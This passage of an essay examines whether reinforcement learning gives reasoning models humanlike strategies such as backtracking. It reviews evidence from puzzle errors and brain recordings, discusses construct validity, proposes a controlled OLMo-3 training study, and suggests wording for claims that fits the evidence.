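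Programs of this kind accounted for about half of people's wrong answers and about half of the models'. The rules behind people's mistakes were simpler than the correct ones. On the puzzles with programs written by people, the edited programs were 19% shorter than the originals, compared with 5% when the researchers applied the same procedure to correct answers. About a fifth of the human mistakes that the programs captured fitted only some of the worked examples. The reasoning models had similar weaknesses. They oversimplified, settled for rules that explained only part of the evidence and misjudged which features depended on which. The extent of these weaknesses varied with the models' reasoning effort.

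Knowing the probable rule behind a mistake is more informative than knowing that two solvers failed the same puzzle, but it is still evidence about choices and errors. LeGris and colleagues point out that a program describes the rule someone applied, not how they arrived at it. Different programs can also produce the same wrong grid, and the method can only find rules close to the correct one. With only two to five examples, almost any solver could mistakenly settle on a simple rule that fits most of them.

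A fitted model can also reveal differences between people and language models, for example in how they judge causes. Suppose that rain or a sprinkler can make a lawn wet. If the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, but people typically lower their estimate by too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* reports that most language models lacked this bias and followed the rules more strictly than people, who seemed to allow for causes that the problem hadn't mentioned.

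### Predicting brain activity

*Human-like learning in reasoning models*, by Botos, Kumar and colleagues, used recordings of people playing unfamiliar games in a functional MRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. It compared a large reasoning model with agents that learn from rewards by trial and error and agents that plan with an explicit model of the game. The reasoning model came closest to people's behaviour while the players were discovering how the games worked.

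The researchers fitted formulas that predict the brain recordings from each system's internal activity. In brain regions that earlier work had linked to building theories of a game, the reasoning model's activity predicted the recordings about ten times better than either kind of agent's did.

*Learning to Play, Thinking Like Us*, an online summary of the study, attributes the match with brain activity to how the model represents the game at each instant, not to the planning or reasoning that follows. Suppose a player and a model both register that a key is lying beside a locked door. Their internal states may be similar at that point, even if the player walks straight to the key and the model writes three pages of reasoning first. At most, the match supports likeness in one part of the algorithm, the representation of the problem.

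A large model contains far more numbers than a small agent, so a formula based on them can predict brain activity better simply because it has more inputs. Researchers have to allow for this. Vankov and colleagues describe a problem with Brain-Score, which rates image-recognition models by how well they predict brain activity. When researchers manipulated the images, they found that the predictions had depended largely on the backgrounds rather than the objects. Several of the same critics had earlier complained, in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, that comparisons between neural networks and people rarely include severe tests, meaning tests that a mistaken account would probably fail.

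### What these results say about training

None of these experiments compared a single model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show that it caused any of the likenesses. It could plausibly have taught models to write more on harder problems. Short attempts at a hard problem mostly fail, so the reward goes to long ones, whereas an easy problem puts less pressure on the model to write more because short attempts also succeed. Imitating longer demonstrations for harder problems, as Vankov and colleagues propose, would teach a model the same thing. R1 went through both kinds of training, so its traces can't distinguish between these explanations.

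The closest available comparison is between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. In Arthur's study, the correlation between trace length and people's times was 0.33 for R1 and 0.20 for V3, a difference too small to be reliable with 160 problems. The difference was clearer on Wang's ARC data, where the correlation was −0.05 for V3 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.30 for the reasoning models. But V3 solved fewer than 5% of those puzzles, and R1 also differs from V3 because it learned from reasoning traces.

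Hu and Wang cite an earlier study by Hu and colleagues that seems more favourable to reinforcement learning. Models trained that way had an average correlation of 0.64 with people's times, compared with 0.34 for models trained to imitate their traces. Hu and Wang conclude that humanlike allocation of effort emerges from "active reinforcement learning". The gap suggests that copying long traces isn't enough to reproduce the match. But the models trained with reinforcement learning may have started from base models that already wrote more on harder problems, in which case reinforcement learning may have preserved the match without creating it.

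Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't seem to be necessary for language models to make humanlike errors. People test an "if … then" rule more successfully when it concerns a realistic situation than when it is arbitrary. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) reports the same pattern in several older models, including Chinchilla, a base model.

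Training for correct answers may even make models respond less like people. In Studdiford and Lupyan's tests, R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average, but both matched people's responses less closely than weaker models did. These models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning. Still, the result agrees with Binz and colleagues' finding that reasoning models predict people's choices slightly worse than their base models do.

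## Standards for a well-grounded claim

A model can score higher than people on a test while answering less like them, so no single result can settle whether reinforcement learning produced humanlike reasoning strategies. A word count may be enough to establish the weakest part of that claim, but the strongest part requires an experiment that nobody has run.

### From a word count to a human procedure

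The table lists these claims roughly in order of strength, with backtracking as the example.

| Claim | Evidence required | Rival explanation to exclude | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase such as "wait" became more frequent | Uses per thousand tokens before and during training, with the same prompts and sampling | Longer answers or a new length limit | The rate doesn't rise |
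| The model backtracks more | Labels that people have checked at every checkpoint | The judge's mistakes changed along with the model's style | People's labels show no rise |
| Backtracking helps the model answer correctly | Continuations with the backtracking step intact, and with neutral text in its place | The extra text helped, whatever its content | Accuracy is the same either way |
| The reward caused the change | Several training runs, plus control runs with uninformative rewards | Luck in one run, or a side effect of the algorithm | The control runs change as much |
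| Backtracking is a strategy | More backtracking from dead ends than from positions that can still succeed | A habit of starting again regardless | The model abandons good and bad positions equally often |
| The strategy is humanlike in its choices and errors | On new problems, training brings the model closer to people | Any competent solver would make the same choices | The base model or a simple search program comes just as close |
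| The strategy works as the human one does | Problems on which the human procedure and its rivals predict different results | Another procedure that usually gives the same results | The model's results fit a rival procedure |

The popular claim requires evidence that backtracking helps, that the reward caused the change in backtracking and that the model chooses as people do. It doesn't depend on the phrase or on more backtracking overall. A model that learned when to backtrack might do it less often than before, because it no longer abandons good approaches.

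### Whether a score measures backtracking

Researchers can count the sentences in which a model returns to an earlier step. What they want to know about is the tendency to leave a failing approach, which is a construct, meaning something that nobody can measure directly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, contrasts constructs such as openness to experience with height. A measure has construct validity if it reflects the construct it is meant to reflect. Psychologists look for three kinds of evidence:

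- convergent evidence, that different measures of the construct agree
- discriminant evidence, that the measure doesn't follow unrelated things just as closely
- predictive evidence, that scores forecast something outside the test

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed setting out these expectations in a nomological network, a map of how a construct should relate to other constructs and to things people can observe. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should draw this map before they build a test, since a construct such as reasoning gets its meaning from these relationships.

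Number puzzles such as Countdown and the Game of 24 are a good place to start measuring backtracking. A program can track which numbers remain after each move and detect when the model returns to an earlier set, and its record should agree with human coders' labels. The resulting backtracking score shouldn't simply reflect the trace's length or how often the model writes "wait". It should also predict success better on new puzzles with tempting dead ends than on those where the obvious first move works.

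Length is the likeliest contaminant. Suppose that counts of backtracking and verification have a correlation of 0.60 across traces, which might look like evidence of a general ability to reflect. If each count also has a correlation of 0.80 with length, the correlation with length held constant is

(0.60 − 0.80 × 0.80) / √[(1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.80²)] = −0.04 / 0.36 ≈ −0.11.

The apparent ability has disappeared because it reflected the length of the traces, and longer traces contained more of everything. Kearns describes a similar problem with benchmark scores, where factors meant to measure a model's abilities are often proxies for its size.

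Kearns also doubts that released language models form a population in the way people do. Companies may release only the models that test well, and the field changes quickly. Correlations across a leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that a measure of backtracking is valid. Comparing many traces from one model, or repeated training runs, is better.

Even good convergent evidence can mean less in a model than in a person. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave four older models a 13-item survey about Amazon's product recommendations and reported that the answers generally met the standard validity criteria. But each model saw its previous answers before giving the next, so related answers may have agreed because the model stayed consistent with its earlier text. Likewise, a model that has written "that didn't work" is likely to write "let me go back" next, so two labels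 from the same trace are not independent measures.

Freiesleben considers a stricter standard from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, which requires that a construct exist and cause the test scores. Freiesleben rejects it for language models because it is hard to show that a broad ability like reasoning exists inside one. Backtracking is a much narrower construct, and researchers can test its effect by removing a backtracking step. The stricter standard is worth attempting for backtracking because "reinforcement learning produced a strategy that helps" is a causal claim, which correlations alone can't support.

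When the data contradict the map, either the measure or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben suggests doubting the benchmark first. That is reasonable given how badly an LLM judge can mislead, but it also lets researchers rescue any theory they like. They can guard against this by deciding in advance which results would count against the measure and which against the theory.

### Fair conditions for people and models

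*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a system knows from what it shows. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do know. Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or adapt the task to each. In one study, image-recognition software labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the software's labels, they agreed with it more often than expected by chance.

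In a number puzzle, a model can refer back to everything it has written, so people should have an on-screen record of their moves. Limiting people and the model to the same number of moves would be fairer than trying to convert minutes into tokens. The base model should be tested with several prompts, because the incidental demands of a task can hide an ability, as Hu and Frank warn in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024).

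*Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (Frank, 2023) recommends borrowing methods from research on children. *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) offers 14 pieces of practical advice, including designing controls for the shortcuts a model might take. In a well-known test, models had to work out what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." Deleting the first half of the sentence should have made the question unanswerable, but models still scored above chance, so some of their success had come from word associations.

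Hiding the target can also test whether a model backtracks in response to dead ends. Suppose the target is 30 and the numbers left are 7 and 4. No operation on them gives 30 (the closest is 28), so this is a dead end, whereas 6 and 5 can be multiplied to give 30. Someone who can't see the target can't tell which pair is the dead end. If a model backtracks from 7 and 4 just as often when the target is hidden, it isn't responding to the dead end.

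### A study worked through

OLMo-3 is the natural candidate for a full test because its developers released the training data, the code, the intermediate checkpoints and a 7-billion-parameter model trained by zero-RL (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Other researchers already use these materials. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares three lines of training, including zero-RL, that start from the same OLMo-3 base model. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about twenty pretraining checkpoints from each of several open models.

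OLMo-3's base model had already seen reasoning traces in mid-training, so half the runs should start from a second base model, made by repeating mid-training without those traces. This adds to the cost, but it gives the study a chance to detect a behaviour that reinforcement learning created.

1. **Register the predictions.** Before any training, the researchers publish their definitions, their main comparisons and the results that would refute each claim. They also state their linking hypotheses, for example that the order of operations in a trace corresponds to the order in a person's speech. Shah and colleagues advise testing more than one.
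2. **Train several times.** From each base model, six runs receive correct rewards on ordinary mathematics problems, with no number puzzles among them. In six control runs, the program shuffles the rewards within each group of answers, so they carry no information about which answers were correct. The length limit never changes. If correct rewards made no difference, all six rewarded runs would outrank all six controls only once in 924 studies. With three runs of each kind, that would happen once in 20.
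3. **Collect traces.** At ten checkpoints per run, including the start, the model attempts 60 new puzzles 40 times each. That makes 2,400 traces per checkpoint and 576,000 in all.
4. **Have people check the coding.** At each of the ten stages, two people label 200 traces without knowing which runs they came from. The sample includes traces that the LLM judge flagged and traces that it didn't, so that both kinds of mistake show up. The judge should also come from a different model family, as Ivanova advises. Wurgaft and colleagues needed 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 transcripts by hand, and at that pace each coder would need about 330 hours.
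5. **Alter the steps.** The researchers choose 300 places where the model backtracked. They have it continue 50 times with the step intact and 50 times with neutral text of the same length instead. The result for any one place could be off by 20 percentage points, but the average over 300 should be accurate to within a few.
6. **Give people the same puzzles.** Forty usable transcripts per puzzle would be close to the median of 45 that Kargupta and colleagues collected for each of their problems. Wurgaft and colleagues kept 77% of their trials, so at ten puzzles each the study needs about 310 people. At the $6.35 base payment in that study, they would cost just under $2,000 before bonuses and fees.

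The design is feasible, though training would account for most of the expense. *Probe with Participation Trophies* already applied random-reward training to 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 and reported the outcome for every seed. Repetition matters because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a single model that matches people shows at most that such a match is possible.

To measure likeness, the researchers could compare what people and models do after reaching a dead end. Let pᵢ be the share of cases in which people respond in way i, and qᵢ the model's share. The distance between them is

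D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

which is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The figures below are invented.

| After a dead end | People | Base model | Trained model | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes back one move | 60% | 30% | 55% | 100% |
| Starts again | 30% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Repeats a failed move | 10% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Distance from people | – | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

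Here, training has brought the model closer to people than either the base model or a program that always retreats by one move. People also differ from one another. If two random halves of the human sample were 0.05 apart, we should not expect a model to get much closer than that.

The study also needs a test on which a humanlike strategy and an effective one would give different results, and puzzles that require division provide one. In the Game of 24, people often failed because they never tried dividing. A systematic search program doesn't skip division, and rewarding a model for correct answers should tend to stop it from doing so. The researchers can therefore pair puzzles that require division with puzzles that don't, matched for how much searching a program needs to solve them. A humanlike solver should do much worse on the division puzzles. Using new target numbers avoids famous examples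 such as 3, 3, 8 and 8, which make 24 as 8 / (3 − 8/3). Such examples would be useless because the model has probably seen the answers.

People might neglect division because it doesn't occur to them, or because they think of it but avoid fractions. If they are avoiding fractions, they should divide readily when the result is a whole number, as in 8 / 2. A model that uses the same procedure as people should show whichever pattern they show.

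### What each outcome would license

If backtracking increased equally in the rewarded runs and the controls, the researchers could say that training changed the behaviour, but not that success reinforced it. If it increased only in the rewarded runs, but replacing the backtracking steps with neutral text did not change accuracy, the reward would have made the model produce more backtracking text that did not help it answer correctly.

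The popular claim would be better supported if backtracking increased only after dead ends and only in the rewarded runs, and if accuracy dropped when the steps were replaced. That would show that reinforcement learning produced a strategy, though the sense in which it was "produced" would depend on the base model. To say that training created the behaviour, the researchers would need a much larger sample from the base model that hadn't seen reasoning traces. Finding no cases in 2,400 traces still allows a rate of up to about 1 in 800, and ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 traces.

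To call the strategy humanlike, researchers would also need to show that the model's behavior moved closer to people's in the rewarded runs but not in the controls, and that the trained model came closer to people than the search program does. The division puzzles could still give a mixed result. A model that retreats from dead ends as people do, but divides whenever division helps, backtracks like a person but doesn't choose moves like one. If the model also reproduced people's pattern with fractions and whole numbers, the researchers would have some evidence of a shared procedure on these puzzles. That evidence would come from a 7-billion-parameter model and might not hold for R1-Zero, which has nearly a hundred times as many parameters.

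### Is the standard stricter than the one for people?

It may seem unfair to ask for proof that a model's "wait, that's wrong" reflects a change of mind, since we don't usually ask for it when an adult says the same words.

Adults get the benefit of the doubt partly because much other evidence supports it, including decades of experiments on memory and speech. Psychologists are far less generous with infants. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 NeurIPS keynote, describes a 2007 study in which babies watched a wooden puppet struggle up a hill while a second puppet helped it or a third pushed it down. The babies nearly always reached for the helper afterward, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful individuals. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the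 helpful scenes. When it bounced in both kinds of scene, the babies' choices split evenly. One of the original researchers replied with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Almost no claim about reasoning traces has faced a standard as strict as these 17 years of argument over one inference.

The objection has some force, because *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that critics can judge machines against an inflated picture of people. Researchers should therefore give people every test that the model takes. If most people fail to backtrack from a planted dead end, a model's failure to do so is no evidence that it is unlike them. Researchers should also check whether the model falls within the range of individual people, because the average adult is too narrow a target. Firestone notes that a small child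 would probably get a low behavioural score on Brain-Score despite having a human brain.

### Is "humanlike" worth keeping?

Some engineers would happily drop the word "humanlike", because if a model catches its mistakes, it may not matter to them whether it does so as a person would. Claims about usefulness should omit the word, since it adds nothing to them.

Testing whether a model reasons as people do can help researchers predict behaviour that they couldn't predict from its accuracy alone. The NeurIPS essay describes a study of simple grid puzzles in which models received the colours as numbers. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one puzzle, Google's Gemini based its rule on the numerical values of the colour codes, which people never saw. Changing which number stands for which colour should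 make no difference to someone who uses the intended rule, but it could easily make Gemini's rule fail.

Leaving out "humanlike" wouldn't remove the problem either because, as Freiesleben points out, people interpret "reasoning" in a machine as they would in a person and draw broad conclusions from it. "Reflects" and "realises" can lead readers to the same conclusions. It is better to name the specific likeness, for example "starts again after a dead end about as often as people do", and to leave out "humanlike" when no one has compared the model with people.

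### What outsiders can't test

Most of the proposed study is impossible on a closed model. Ivanova notes that outsiders can't check whether such a model was trained on the test items or the task. They may also be unable to repeat an experiment, because the company can change or withdraw the model. She mentions the argument that psychological tests of closed models should stop, but expects them to continue because the results have practical uses. She suggests that basic research prioritize open models.

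The claims outsiders can test depend on what a company releases. If it withholds the raw traces, they can't code the model's behaviour, remove a step or continue from an altered one. A published summary is no substitute, because its writer, human or model, may have added or removed hesitations. Without the weights, outsiders can't examine the model's internal activity. Without the checkpoints, they can't compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, and without the training data, they can't tell whether it learned a habit from another model's traces.

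Anyone who can query a closed model can still test its final answers, for example by checking whether it fails on puzzles that require division or gives the same wrong answers as people. Such tests can show that its answers are humanlike, but not how it reached them or whether reinforcement learning was responsible. A company could provide some of the missing evidence, without publishing its model, if it let outsiders register the predictions, ran the tests on its own checkpoints and released all the counts.

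DeepSeek's models fall in between. Researchers can run both R1-Zero and its base model and alter their traces, but without the pretraining data they can only make informed guesses about where the habits came from.

### Wording that fits the evidence

The table suggests wording for each kind of evidence. The numbers are again invented.

| If the researchers have | They can write |
|---|---|
| Word counts | "'Wait' became three times as common per thousand tokens in this run." |
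| Labels checked by people | "The model returned to earlier steps more often after training." |
| Altered steps | "Returning to an earlier step raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 points." |
| Rewarded and control runs | "Rewarding correct answers made the model backtrack more often." |
| Dead ends and live positions | "The model learned to backtrack mainly from dead ends." |
| People on the same problems | "On these puzzles, training brought the model's choices after a dead end closer to people's." |
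| A test between procedures | "The model avoided fractions as people did, which a systematic search doesn't predict." |

Each claim should include the name of the model, the kind of problem and the number of training runs. "Emerged" is best avoided unless researchers have looked for the behaviour in a large sample of the base model's outputs. "Aha moment" needs quotation marks if the only evidence is that the model wrote the words.

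*AI Mental Models* (Anthony, 2026) mostly claims no more than its evidence supports. Anthony trained a tiny network to predict how people answer 64 logic problems. On problems held out of training, the part called "deliberation" predicted people's answers better than the part called "intuition", with correlations of 0.82 and 0.73. The paper describes "reasoning-like internal organization" and explicitly doesn't claim that the network searches for counterexamples or revises its conclusions, as people may do. The labels are less well supported. The "deliberation" part doesn't work through a problem in successive steps, and it may predict better because it has nearly three times as many parameters as the "intuition" part. "Larger pathway" and "smaller pathway" would have described the two parts without suggesting that either deliberates.
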